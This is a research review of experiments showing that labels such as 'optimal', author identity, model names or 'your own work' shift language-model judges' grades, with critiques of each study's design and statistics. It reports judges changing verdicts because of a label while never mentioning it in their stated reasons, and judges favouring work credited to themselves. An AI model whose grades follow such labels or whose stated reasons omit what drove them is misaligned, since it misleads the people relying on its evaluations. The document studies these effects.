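Some outside evidence suggests that having a name can raise a score. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the file name. Each model scored each document 152 times under each of six names. A document with a person's name in its file name scored higher than the same document called "Document", and an uninformative name often led to a lower score than a person's or a model's name. These effects were typically 0.1 to 0.2 points, far smaller than those Malacaria and Zhang found.

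But Popov's judges saw one document at a time, so no name could stand out from others beside it. In a second study, with 90 machine-written texts, he tested a name ending in "_v2", which is distinctive but gives little indication of quality. He plots the marks for each text but gives no average effect for that name, so his study also lacks the neutral comparison missing from Malacaria and Zhang's experiment.

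Experiment 3 did not use verbal grades such as "excellent", and the label still added 1.98 points. That makes it easier to set aside a simpler explanation, that the label led judges straight to the top grade because the main prompt's definition of "excellent" also contained the word "optimal".

### Wins between separate runs

A win means that the poor portfolio, when falsely labeled optimal, scored higher than the real optimum had in the earlier blind run. It doesn't show that a judge who saw both portfolios preferred the poor one, because the paper doesn't report what the optimum scored in the prompt with the false label. A direct comparison could show more wins, because the judges graded comparatively and a high grade for the supposed optimum could have pushed the real one's grade down. It could also show fewer, if judges who saw both portfolios kept the real optimum ahead.

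Verdicts can also differ between separate runs by chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judges changed about 14 per cent of their verdicts on pairs of answers when they repeated the same evaluation. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases on one benchmark. Some wins would therefore occur even without a label.

For Experiment 1, the published grade distributions allow a rough estimate of how many reversals would occur by chance. If a blind grade is drawn at random for each portfolio, the poor portfolio's grade is higher than the optimum's about 4 per cent of the time. The observed rate with the label was 26 per cent, so chance explains little of it. The paper does not give these distributions for Experiments 2 and 3, where the gaps are smaller and chance reversals are more likely.

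Another of Malacaria and Zhang's tests suggests that the judges did not become more generous overall between the blind run and the later ones. They swapped the model names on the four language models' portfolios, ran the judges again and compared the results with the same blind grades. For portfolios that carried the judge's own name, the average shift over all four judges was zero, and no single judge's average moved by more than 0.33. A general rise large enough to produce a 1.68-point shift should have appeared in these grades.

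The order in which the judges saw the portfolios may also have affected the results. Malacaria and Zhang call the true optimum "defender_A" when they describe the false-label condition, and they do not mention shuffling the list in their account of the judging. If the codes always followed the same order, the judges saw the optimum first every time. In Gondara and colleagues' study, the model Nemotron chose the first-listed of four answers in 67.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected without a position effect, while DeepSeek favoured the last. A fixed order could therefore have widened or narrowed the quality gap and changed the number of wins. It would affect the label shift less, because that measure compares the poor portfolio with itself, presumably in the same position.

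### How much evidence 108 grades contain

The 108 grades for each portfolio come from only 28 responses. A judge that relies on the label under a graph's tight budget will probably also rely on it under the generous budget in the same response. The grades can also influence one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes judges whose verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria assessed in the same call, even though the answer stays the same.

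A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the cost. With about 3.9 grades per response and a correlation r between grades in the same response, the number of independent grades is roughly:

108 ÷ (1 + 2.9 × r)

If r is 0.5, the 108 grades carry as much information as about 44 independent ones, and if r is 1, only as much as 28. Malacaria and Zhang call the difference in Experiment 3 significant, but they don't name the test or say whether it allowed for this grouping. The grouping is unlikely to overturn the main shift of 1.68, because that shift is so large. The 0.56-point lead in Experiment 3 is less secure, although all four judges agreed on its direction.

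More budgets or repeats would not make up for having only seven graphs. Popov found that a label's effect often depended on the document. For Gemini 4 Argon, the difference between a file name with the surname Chen and one with the name Sergey averaged −0.05, but it was +0.24 on one document and −0.35 on another. The cyber-defence averages could hide similar differences between graphs.

### People, and the authors' reply

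Malacaria and Zhang did not show the labelled portfolios to human security experts, so their results don't show whether a language model is easier to mislead than the person it might replace. Labels can sway people too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments that contained a fallacy averaged 2.40 with no author label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label.

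The three language models in that study showed no significant difference between any two labels. One of them was GPT-5.2, the version of ChatGPT that raised its grades for the poor cyber defence, so the same model can be swayed by one kind of label and not by another. "Written by human" is also a much weaker claim about quality than "optimal". Other research has found humans and models to be more alike. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both trusted identical text more when it was labelled as human-written.

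Malacaria and Zhang used no human experts, but they argue that their main comparisons don't need a true measure of quality. If the same portfolio gets a much higher grade after being renamed, the name affected the grade, whether the judge is a model or a person. They add that security experts often disagree about the best use of a budget, so expert opinion wouldn't be an objective standard either.

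This is a good reply to doubts about the grades themselves or the realism of the attack graphs. It gives less support to the claim that a bad plan beat a good one, because that claim compares two different portfolios and relies on the formal risk model to determine which is better. It also doesn't solve the design problems, since identical contents cannot show whether praise or salience raised the grade, and 28 responses still can't be counted as 108 independent ones. Human experts' disagreements make them a poor source of correct answers, but an experiment could still measure how much the same labels change their grades.

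The paper is a preprint, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. Malacaria and Zhang print a detailed outline of the main judging prompt and the replacement wording for Experiment 2, which is enough to repeat Experiments 1 and 2 closely. Repeating Experiment 3 would also require its scale, which the paper omits. Popov's study, the nearest equivalent on file names, has public code and results.

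Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to send the text to the models in the same way. Malacaria and Zhang found broadly similar rankings through chat applications and APIs, but they report this for the main evaluation and not for the labels. In a small check on one document, Popov found that adding "from Claude" to the file name raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average mark from 3.56 to 4.25 through one service. The same change made almost no difference through another service (5.57 and 5.58), and it lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49 when he uploaded the files instead of pasting the text.

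## Labels that call the author an expert, a human or a machine

A source label identifies the author but, unlike "optimal", leaves the judge to decide what that implies about quality. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early test of how judges respond to authority, used fabricated citations. According to Ye and colleagues, these citations could make language models' verdicts less accurate. Nahar and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that authority can sway human graders too.

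Ye and colleagues automated this kind of test in CALM, a framework that measures twelve kinds of bias. They had a language model invent a source for one answer in each of 150 pairs. For a book, the model filled in a template with a random surname, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title on the topic and a page number. In the paper's example, two assistants both correctly calculate a product of two vectors, and the weaker answer gains a reference to page 45 of "Understanding Basic Arithmetic". The reference adds nothing to the calculation, so the judge should still prefer the other answer.

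Ye and colleagues report the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The table instead shows the share that changed, and compares it with the share that changed when they simply ran the judge again.

| Judge | Changed after a fake citation | Changed on a plain rerun | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 |
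| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed about 15 per cent of its verdicts after the citation appeared, but it changed almost as many when the prompt stayed the same. Chance explains much less of the change in ChatGPT's verdicts. Invented web addresses had the least effect, and invented books and quotations had more. These figures count changes in either direction, so some changed verdicts may have gone against the answer with the citation.

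Not every change is clearly a mistake, because a citation is part of the answer and good answers often cite sources. A judge that can't look up the cited book has some reason to prefer the answer that appears to rely on it.

### Swapping the labels between two answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the answers unchanged and putting the claim about the author on a separate line. They used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 100 from LitBench, a collection of short stories written in response to prompts.

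Below each pair of answers, the prompt labeled the author of each one. For example, one line might read "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", and the other might attribute Response 2 to an unknown source. The other labels were a human author and a large language model. The judge chose one answer as better and gave a brief reason. It then judged the same answers in the same order with the labels swapped.

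This design controls for differences in answer quality and for any tendency to pick the first answer, because both runs are affected by them. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 62 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown", and in 44 when the labels were reversed. This 18-point difference is the largest effect of any source label on GPT-4o in the study.

The 2025 paper tested two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and colleagues extended the test to six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. They also added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's figures for source and date labels match the 2025 figures in all but one comparison, so the two papers should count as one measurement of that judge.

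### Changed verdicts and net preference

Both papers measure the effect with a "verdict shift rate", but they define it in two ways that can give very different numbers. In the main text, it is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. In the table captions, it is the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two label arrangements.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, first with the labels "human" and "LLM" and then with the labels reversed. The counts here are invented.

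| | Picks first answer after the swap | Picks second answer after the swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked first answer before the swap | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Picked second answer before the swap | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The judge changed 30 verdicts. In 20 of them it followed the "human" label from the first answer to the second, and in the other 10 it moved the opposite way. The rate is 30 per cent by the definition in the text, but 55 − 45 = 10 points by the definition in the captions, where changes in opposite directions cancel out.

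The published figures are net differences, since some are negative, such as −6 for Claude 3 Haiku with gender labels, and a share of verdicts can't be negative. A net difference gives only the minimum number of verdicts that changed. With GPT-4o and the "expert" label, 62 and 44 first choices are compatible with anything from 18 to 94 changed verdicts out of 100.

This matters most for labels that seem to have no effect. The gender labels produced net differences between −6 and +4 points, so no judge strongly favoured one gender overall. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to these labels, but individual verdicts may still have changed. A label that helped men on some questions and women on others would also give a net difference near zero.

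The missing counts also make the smaller effects hard to assess, and neither paper reports a significance test. GPT-4o favoured "human" over "unknown" by 7 points on ELI5. If only seven verdicts changed, all in favour of "human", chance would produce a result that lopsided less than 2 per cent of the time. If 21 changed, 14 in favour and 7 against, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 19 per cent of the time.

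### Expert, human, machine, unknown

Marioriyad and colleagues use these comparisons to rank the labels from most to least preferred: expert, human, language model, unknown. The lower part of this ranking is based on the following net differences from 2025, in percentage points.

| Judge and material | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
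| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench | 6 | 22 | 5 |

Several of these differences are small, but all twelve are in the same direction, and that consistency is better evidence for the order than any single difference. In the 2026 paper, all six judges also favoured "human" over "LLM" on the stories. The difference was 45 points for Gemma, 25 each for Qwen3 and Claude 3 Haiku, 16 for GPT-4o, 11 for Llama and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

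There is less evidence that judges rank "expert" above "human". Only GPT-4o was given the "expert" label, and only on ELI5 against "unknown". It preferred "expert" over "unknown" by 18 points and "human" over "unknown" by 7, which suggests that the "expert" label has a stronger effect, but no judge compared the two labels directly.

The "unknown" label could also influence a judge, so it isn't a blind condition. Its wording was that the answer "was generated by an unknown source", while the human and expert labels used "written". A judge could take "generated" as a hint that a machine was involved, or distrust an answer because its origin was explicitly called unknown. The prompt template has a version with no labels, but both papers report results only for labelled pairs, so readers can't calculate a label shift or tell whether "expert" helped one answer or "unknown" harmed the other.

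The raw figures from 2025 also show an effect that the swap does not measure. On LitBench, averaged over both arrangements, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first story 82 per cent of the time when the labels were "human" and "unknown", but only about 56 per cent of the time when they were "LLM" and "unknown". The stories and their positions were the same, so the labels seem to have changed how strongly the judge favoured the first position as well as which author it favoured. The 26-point difference is larger than any of the net differences in the table, and the papers do not explain it.

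### Do creative tasks amplify the effect?

The largest of these preferences for human authors were on the stories. Marioriyad and colleagues claim that open-ended creative tasks amplify the effect of labels in general. Averaged over all judges and kinds of label, the net difference was about 23 points on LitBench and 18 on ELI5. They say this pattern holds for nearly every kind of label, including those that give a date.

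The results for dates contradict this. In these tests, one answer had a line saying it was written recently, in 2025, and the other had a line saying it was written a long time ago, in 1950. The figures are net preferences for the newer date, in percentage points.

| Judge | ELI5 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 29 |
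| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51 or less | 71 |

Five of the six judges responded more strongly to the date on ELI5's factual questions than on LitBench's stories, averaging 30 points and 20 points respectively. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, whose 71 points on LitBench raise the average for all six judges there to 28. The 2025 paper, which used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also described date labels as more powerful in factual question answering.

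A simpler explanation is that judges respond more to a label when it seems relevant to the task. A scientific answer from 1950 may well be out of date, whereas a story doesn't become wrong with age. Who wrote a story may seem to matter more, since readers often value originality and personal experience in fiction. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it is hard to reconcile with Claude 3 Haiku's result. If it is correct, the judges' preference for newer factual answers was a sensible inference from false information.

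### How often the judge mentions the label

The second measure in both papers is the cue acknowledgement rate, the share of written reasons that explicitly mention the label. In the 2025 paper, it was zero for both judges in every condition. GPT-4o changed at least 18 of its 100 verdicts when the "expert" and "unknown" labels were swapped, but its written reasons were about qualities such as clarity and completeness, never the author's expertise. In the 2026 paper, the rate for human and machine labels was at most 2 per cent for any judge.

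Two judges, Gemma and Qwen3, mentioned other labels more often. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the date in 46 per cent of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57 per cent, yet both strongly favoured the newer answer. Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its reasons, although its net preference on that label was only 3 points. A mention is therefore a poor guide to whether a label changed the verdict. On LitBench, both judges mentioned these labels in 5 per cent of their reasons or fewer.

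A low rate isn't always a sign of concealment. If a judge would have picked the same answer under any label, it has no reason to mention the label, so the most informative rate would cover only the verdicts that changed. The format also discouraged disclosure, because the prompt asked for a brief reason and listed it after the choice. Even so, a rate of exactly zero means that GPT-4o left the label out in every case where it did make a difference. (Whether labels also alter the content of the reasons is a separate question.)

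When Ye and colleagues added fake citations to answers, by contrast, judges openly gave the citations as a reason for preferring an answer. The difference may arise because a citation inside an answer is an acceptable reason for a grader to give.

### The same labels shown to people and models

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how source labels affect people and language models. The study used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a human professional and one by GPT-4o. Experts checked that the answers were comparable in length, format and relevance. Each answer could be labelled as written by a human or by AI, regardless of who wrote it, which separates the effect of the label from any real difference between the answers.

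In the human part of the study, researchers recorded the eye movements of 40 people in a laboratory as each read 12 answers. No one saw the same answer under both labels. The participants rated each answer on several five-point scales, including credibility and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

| Who wrote the answer | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
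| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People's trust ratings were higher when an answer was labelled as human rather than AI, by 0.11 points for the professionals' answers and 0.14 for GPT-4o's. The real author made a larger difference. GPT-4o's answers were rated 0.25 points higher than the professionals' when both carried the human label and 0.22 higher when both carried the AI label. GPT-4o's answers labelled as AI also averaged higher than the professionals' answers labelled as human (3.78 against 3.67). If trust counts as quality, the label shift was smaller than the quality gap, in the sense used for the cyber-defence plans.

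Sun and colleagues report conflicting statistics on which effect was larger. In the text, they report a standardised effect of 0.39 for the label (p < 0.001) and describe the effect of the real author as smaller. Their table, which is consistent with the averages, gives 0.23 for the label (p = 0.01) and 0.35 for the real author.

The wording of the human label is also uncertain. It is "Human Authored" in the main text but "Human Professionals" in the description of the laboratory equipment. If participants saw the second version, some of the extra trust may have come from being told that the writer was a professional rather than that the writer was human.

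Eight language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the answers. All eight gave higher average trust scores to answers with the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Like the people, they gave GPT-4o's answers higher trust scores than the professionals' answers.

In a follow-up, Sun and colleagues replaced the author's identity with a meaningless tag, which reasonably approximates a blind condition. Scores with the tag were closer to those with the human label than to those with the AI label. For these models, the difference therefore seems to come mostly from the AI label lowering scores, and little from the human label raising them.

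### Attention and uncertainty

Sun and colleagues also found that people looked at the label more often when it said "human", and at the answer more often when the label said "AI". This fits the idea that a reassuring label makes people read less carefully. Similarly, in Nahar and colleagues' study of fallacies in news comments, people who believed that a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance, finished in 25 minutes on average, about three minutes faster than everyone else.

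For the models, the researchers used attention, a set of internal weights that determine how much each piece of the text contributes to the next step of processing. They could measure it only in open-weight models, whose internal workings are public. At the moment when the model gave its rating, they added up the attention on the label and on the answer, and divided each sum by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in that part of the text:

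log ratio = log(attention per token of the label ÷ attention per token of the answer)

Suppose a label of 10 tokens receives 5 per cent of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens receives 40 per cent. The label then receives 0.5 per cent per token and the answer 0.2 per cent, so the log ratio is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Any value above zero means the label received more attention per token than the answer, although here the answer received eight times as much in total.

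The log ratio was above zero for every model and label, and higher with the human label than with the AI label. Sun and colleagues note that this matches the direction of the eye movements. But the meaningless tag often attracted the most attention without producing the highest trust, so one evidently can't infer a label's effect on the score from the attention it gets. The researchers treat their measurements as correlates, not a causal explanation.

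They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities that a model assigned to the five possible ratings, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each rating. Entropy is higher when the model spreads the probability more evenly across the ratings. It was generally higher with the AI label than with the human label, and the meaningless tag gave results similar to the human label. Entropy matches the trust scores better than attention does, because in both entropy and trust the AI label differed from the other two.

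### Does training on human preferences pass on the habit?

Developers commonly train models on human preferences by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model to produce more of what they chose. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that if people use source labels as a shortcut, this training may teach models to do the same. Their results are compatible with this suggestion, because the label shifted people's and models' judgments in the same direction.

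The similarity could also arise before preference training, if a model learns from ordinary text that readers trust human professionals and are wary of machines. For preference training to be the cause, its data would need to contain source labels or something that served the same purpose. If the people comparing answers didn't know who wrote them, a model could learn little about authors from their choices. A proper test would measure the label effect in one model before and after preference training, then repeat the training with source information removed from the data.

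Nahar and colleagues' results make it less likely that language models simply inherit people's responses to author labels. The label "written by human" made people more tolerant of fallacies but barely changed the three language models' judgments. "Human with AI assistance" had the same effect on people as "human", while "AI with human assistance" had little effect.

### Trust, logic and newer models

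Two of those three models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among Sun and colleagues' judges. The results most likely differ because the judges were asked different questions. Someone who can't check a medical answer has good reason to consider who wrote it, but the author's identity has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. A judge could therefore respond to the label on a medical answer and ignore it on an argument without being inconsistent.

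The labels may also have affected the models slightly, though much less than they affected people. Nahar and colleagues' overall test detected some variation between labels in the models' ratings, with an effect size of 0.02 compared with 0.12 for people, but no two labels differed significantly. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as expert evaluators, did not change this result.

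Both studies used newer judges than Marioriyad and colleagues, whose six models all date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o, the only judge given the "expert" label, came out in May 2024. GPT-5.2 is about a year and a half newer, and Nahar and colleagues also ran checks on two small open-weight models from 2026, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. Neither study compared an expert label with one for an ordinary human author, so they don't show whether the preference behind GPT-4o's 18 points persists in later models.

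In Popov's study of file names, which used more recent judges, a person's name had only a small effect on scores. A name in a file name is a much weaker claim than "written by a human expert in the field", so the effect could be small either because the label is weaker or because the judges are less swayed by labels. Testing Popov's three judges on the swapped author lines from ELI5 and LitBench would separate the two explanations.

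## Labels that name the model, or tell the judge the work is its own

Some source labels name a model, and sometimes that model is the judge. This routinely happens when a developer asks a model to review and improve its own draft.

Self-preference and label effects are easy to confuse. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour work it produced. It can occur even when the prompt doesn't identify the author, for instance because the judge favours its own style or has a fixed standard for what a good answer contains. A label effect depends on the authorship given in the prompt, so it can occur with work the judge didn't produce. If a judge gives a high grade to its own essay with its own name at the top, either effect could be responsible. To separate them, researchers have to put false labels on some of the work.

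### Three model names on thirty blog posts

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested how model names affect the judgments of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. In the first false set, ChatGPT's posts were labelled as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's and Claude's as ChatGPT's. The second rotated the names the other way. The judges voted for the best post under each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

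The names shifted the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the ratings by up to 12, probably partly because a vote records only the winner. When two posts are close, a small change in a judge's opinion can flip the vote. Among the ratings, informativeness changed most and conciseness hardly changed.

The table gives the share of votes that each judge gave to the posts it had written itself, depending on the name they carried.

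| Judge | No name | Its own name | Another model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% (as Claude) |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% (as ChatGPT), 18% (as Gemini) |

The second column is higher than the first only for Claude, so the judges did not simply favour their own names. Gemini's votes for its own posts fell by 34 points when the posts carried its name, and rose above the blind level when they carried Claude's. Across the experiment, posts labelled "Claude" tended to do better and posts labelled "Gemini" worse, whichever model was judging.

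These names therefore seem to work like brands. Training data includes a lot of text about other models, from which a judge may have learned to associate some of them with better writing. When Claude is the judge, either a good reputation or self-preference could explain the rise from 47 to 60 per cent, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Saraf and colleagues write that under the first set of false names, the judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. Their main examples don't fit that description, because the prompt credited the judges' own posts to other models. Gemini gave its 51 per cent to its own posts under Claude's name, and Claude gave its 54 per cent to its own posts under ChatGPT's name.

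The size of the effects is also uncertain. Each false set changed all three names at once, and the vote shares for a title add up to 100 per cent, so a post could gain votes because a rival had lost a helpful name. Some of the published shares, such as 1.34 per cent, can't come from ten single votes, but the paper gives neither the number of repeats nor a significance test.

### The judge's own name on another model's plan

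Malacaria and Zhang rotated names in the same way on the cyber-defence portfolios from the four language models. Each judge saw its own name on one portfolio per budget, and that portfolio always came from a different model. The table gives the label shift for that portfolio, measured against the judge's earlier blind grades.

| Judge | Portfolio that carried the judge's name | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
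| ChatGPT | Grok's | +0.33 |
| Claude | ChatGPT's | +0.11 |
| Gemini | Claude's | −0.26 |
| Grok | Gemini's | −0.19 |
| All four | | 0.0 |

The median shift was zero for every judge. The 1.68-point rise for the poor portfolio labelled "optimal" was about five times the largest shift in this table. "Optimal" is a direct claim about quality, but a judge that sees the name "Claude" has to rely on its own opinion of how well Claude chooses security controls. The name was also less conspicuous because three other portfolios also had model names.

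Malacaria and Zhang conclude that self-preference may not exist in their panel, although their introduction mentions "moderate self-preference effects". This experiment measures the effect of a name, since no judge graded its own plan under its own name. The blind run is more relevant to self-preference, and in that run Gemini and Grok graded their own plans slightly higher than those of the other language models. They are also the two judges whose grades fell when another model's plan carried their name.

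A shift near zero could also hide two effects that cancel out. If the name "Gemini" lowered a plan's grade by half a point with every judge, but Gemini added a quarter of a point to anything with its own name, Gemini's shift would be −0.25, close to the observed figure. Comparing Gemini's shift with the other three judges' shifts for the same portfolio and name would reveal this, but Malacaria and Zhang report only the cases where the name matched the judge. Each judge's figure also comes from just seven responses, so shifts of 0.2 or 0.3 could be due to chance.

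Popov has far more data on recent judges, and he too found no consistent preference for a judge's own name. He compared the scores each judge gave when the file name contained its own model family with those it gave when the file name contained one of its two rivals. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average difference was −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, −0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. As with the surnames he tested, the averages hide much larger effects on single documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals', but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Popov had written all four documents himself, so any claim that a model wrote them was false. When he repeated the study with machine-written texts, he found some self-preference.

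A model's name can mark work as the judge's own only if the judge knows its own name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that judges don't always know it. The paper measured how strongly models associated their own names with words such as "good". The association disappeared in a study that queried the models through an API, where they did not reliably identify themselves, and returned when the researchers told them which model they were. These were word associations rather than grades, but a judge that doesn't know its own name could also be less affected by seeing it. Malacaria and Zhang had each judge state its model name in its output, which would be a way to check whether the judge knows its name.

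### Judging choices instead of writing

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that named no models. It described the work as either "your own selection" or the selection of another language model, so the test did not depend on whether the judge knew which model it was.

Another experiment involved no story writing. Ten models each received a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients (events, characters, settings and styles) and selected 20 as the most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 sets in total. Since every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, a judge could not recognise or favour its own phrasing. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a set 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing.

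The same ten models then judged the sets, scoring each from 1 to 7 on originality, on coherence, on whether the ingredients depended on one another ("dimensionality") and on whether they added up to a story worth telling ("tellability"). In the first experiment they scored all 300 sets blind, three times each.

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues used these blind scores to build 40 pairs per judge, matched for quality by the judge's own scores. Each pair contained one set that the judge had chosen and one that another model had chosen. The judge's average blind scores for the two sets differed by no more than 0.25, and its scores on each criterion by no more than one point.

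The judge then scored both sets under both labels, one set at a time. This 2×2 design crosses the true author with the label. The table shows the average scores.

| Who really chose the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label on identical work (reading across a row) makes a difference of about 0.4 points in both rows, while changing the true author (reading down a column) makes almost no difference.

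Chae and colleagues estimated these effects with a regression that predicts each score from the label and the true author, adjusting for how strict each judge is and how good each set is. An extra term measures whether the label's effect differs when the work really is the judge's own. The estimated effect of the label was +0.43 points, while that of the true author was +0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra term was −0.01, so a false label had about the same effect as a true one.

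Chae and colleagues had picked pairs to which the judge gave nearly equal blind scores, so a difference between true authors at this stage would have meant that the matching had failed. The lack of a difference therefore isn't evidence against self-preference.

The "own" label's effect of 0.43 points is about 7 per cent of the range on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 34 per cent for the false "optimal" label on the poor cyber defence. The effect of the "own" label was larger for originality (+0.53) and dimensionality (+0.57) than for coherence (+0.29) and tellability (+0.32).

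### Raising one's own work or lowering everyone else's

The 0.43 difference between scores under the two labels doesn't show whether "your own" raised scores or "another language model" lowered them. Chae and colleagues answered this by comparing the labelled scores with each judge's blind scores.

| Judge | Shift when labelled its own | Shift when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
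| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The first six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, a pattern that Chae and colleagues call symmetric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were the only two judges that had hardly varied their scores in the blind experiment.

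"Symmetric" describes only the direction of the shifts. In five of those six judges, labeling work as another model's lowered scores clearly more than labeling it as the judge's own raised them. Averaged over all ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, which is about two thirds of the gap between the two labels.

The second label told the judge that the work came from a different author and that this author was a language model. In the study of health answers described earlier, telling models that an AI had written an answer lowered their trust in it, so some of the 0.28 points could be a penalty for machine-made work in general. A third label attributing the set to a person would help separate that penalty from the effect of naming a different author.

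The "own" label also gave the judge information beyond authorship. According to the prompt, the judge had earlier selected these ingredients as the most useful for a story. A judge could take this as its own earlier favourable verdict and score the set to be consistent with it.

### The same labels on research proposals

Sets of story ingredients are an unusual thing to grade, so Chae and colleagues repeated the second experiment with full research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals on three topics, and a model outside the panel, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges scored them from 1 to 10 using a review form from an earlier study of research ideas. Chae and colleagues then formed 85 pairs of proposals whose blind overall scores differed by at most half a point.

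| Criterion | Effect of the "own" label compared with the "other" label |
|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 |
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |

The true author again had no significant effect on any criterion. The label changed the overall score by about 2 per cent of the range, less than a third of its relative effect with the story ingredients. The proposals gave a judge far more to assess, which may have reduced the label's influence, although the matching was also looser.

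Since feasibility scores dropped, the judge can't simply be giving higher marks to anything it believes is its own. Reviewers often consider bold ideas harder to carry out, so a judge that finds a proposal more novel may mark it as less feasible for that reason. But the drop could also be a separate effect of the label, and we can't tell which from the scores.

### How much self-preference is noise?

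In Saraf and colleagues' blind condition, Gemini gave 45 per cent of its votes to its own posts, while the other two judges gave those posts between 7 and 12 per cent of theirs. Results like this are the usual evidence for self-preference, but a judge may favour its own work because the work is good, or because the judge can't tell good work from bad.

In Chae and colleagues' blind experiment, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's sets highly, so what looks like self-preference can reflect the quality of the work. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues estimated an average self-preference of 0.18 points, which fell to zero when they left out the two judges that hardly varied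 their scores.

Leaving out two judges is debatable, so another analysis kept all ten and let self-preference differ from judge to judge. The average was again 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The interval is compatible with no self-preference, but also with an average about as large as the label effect.

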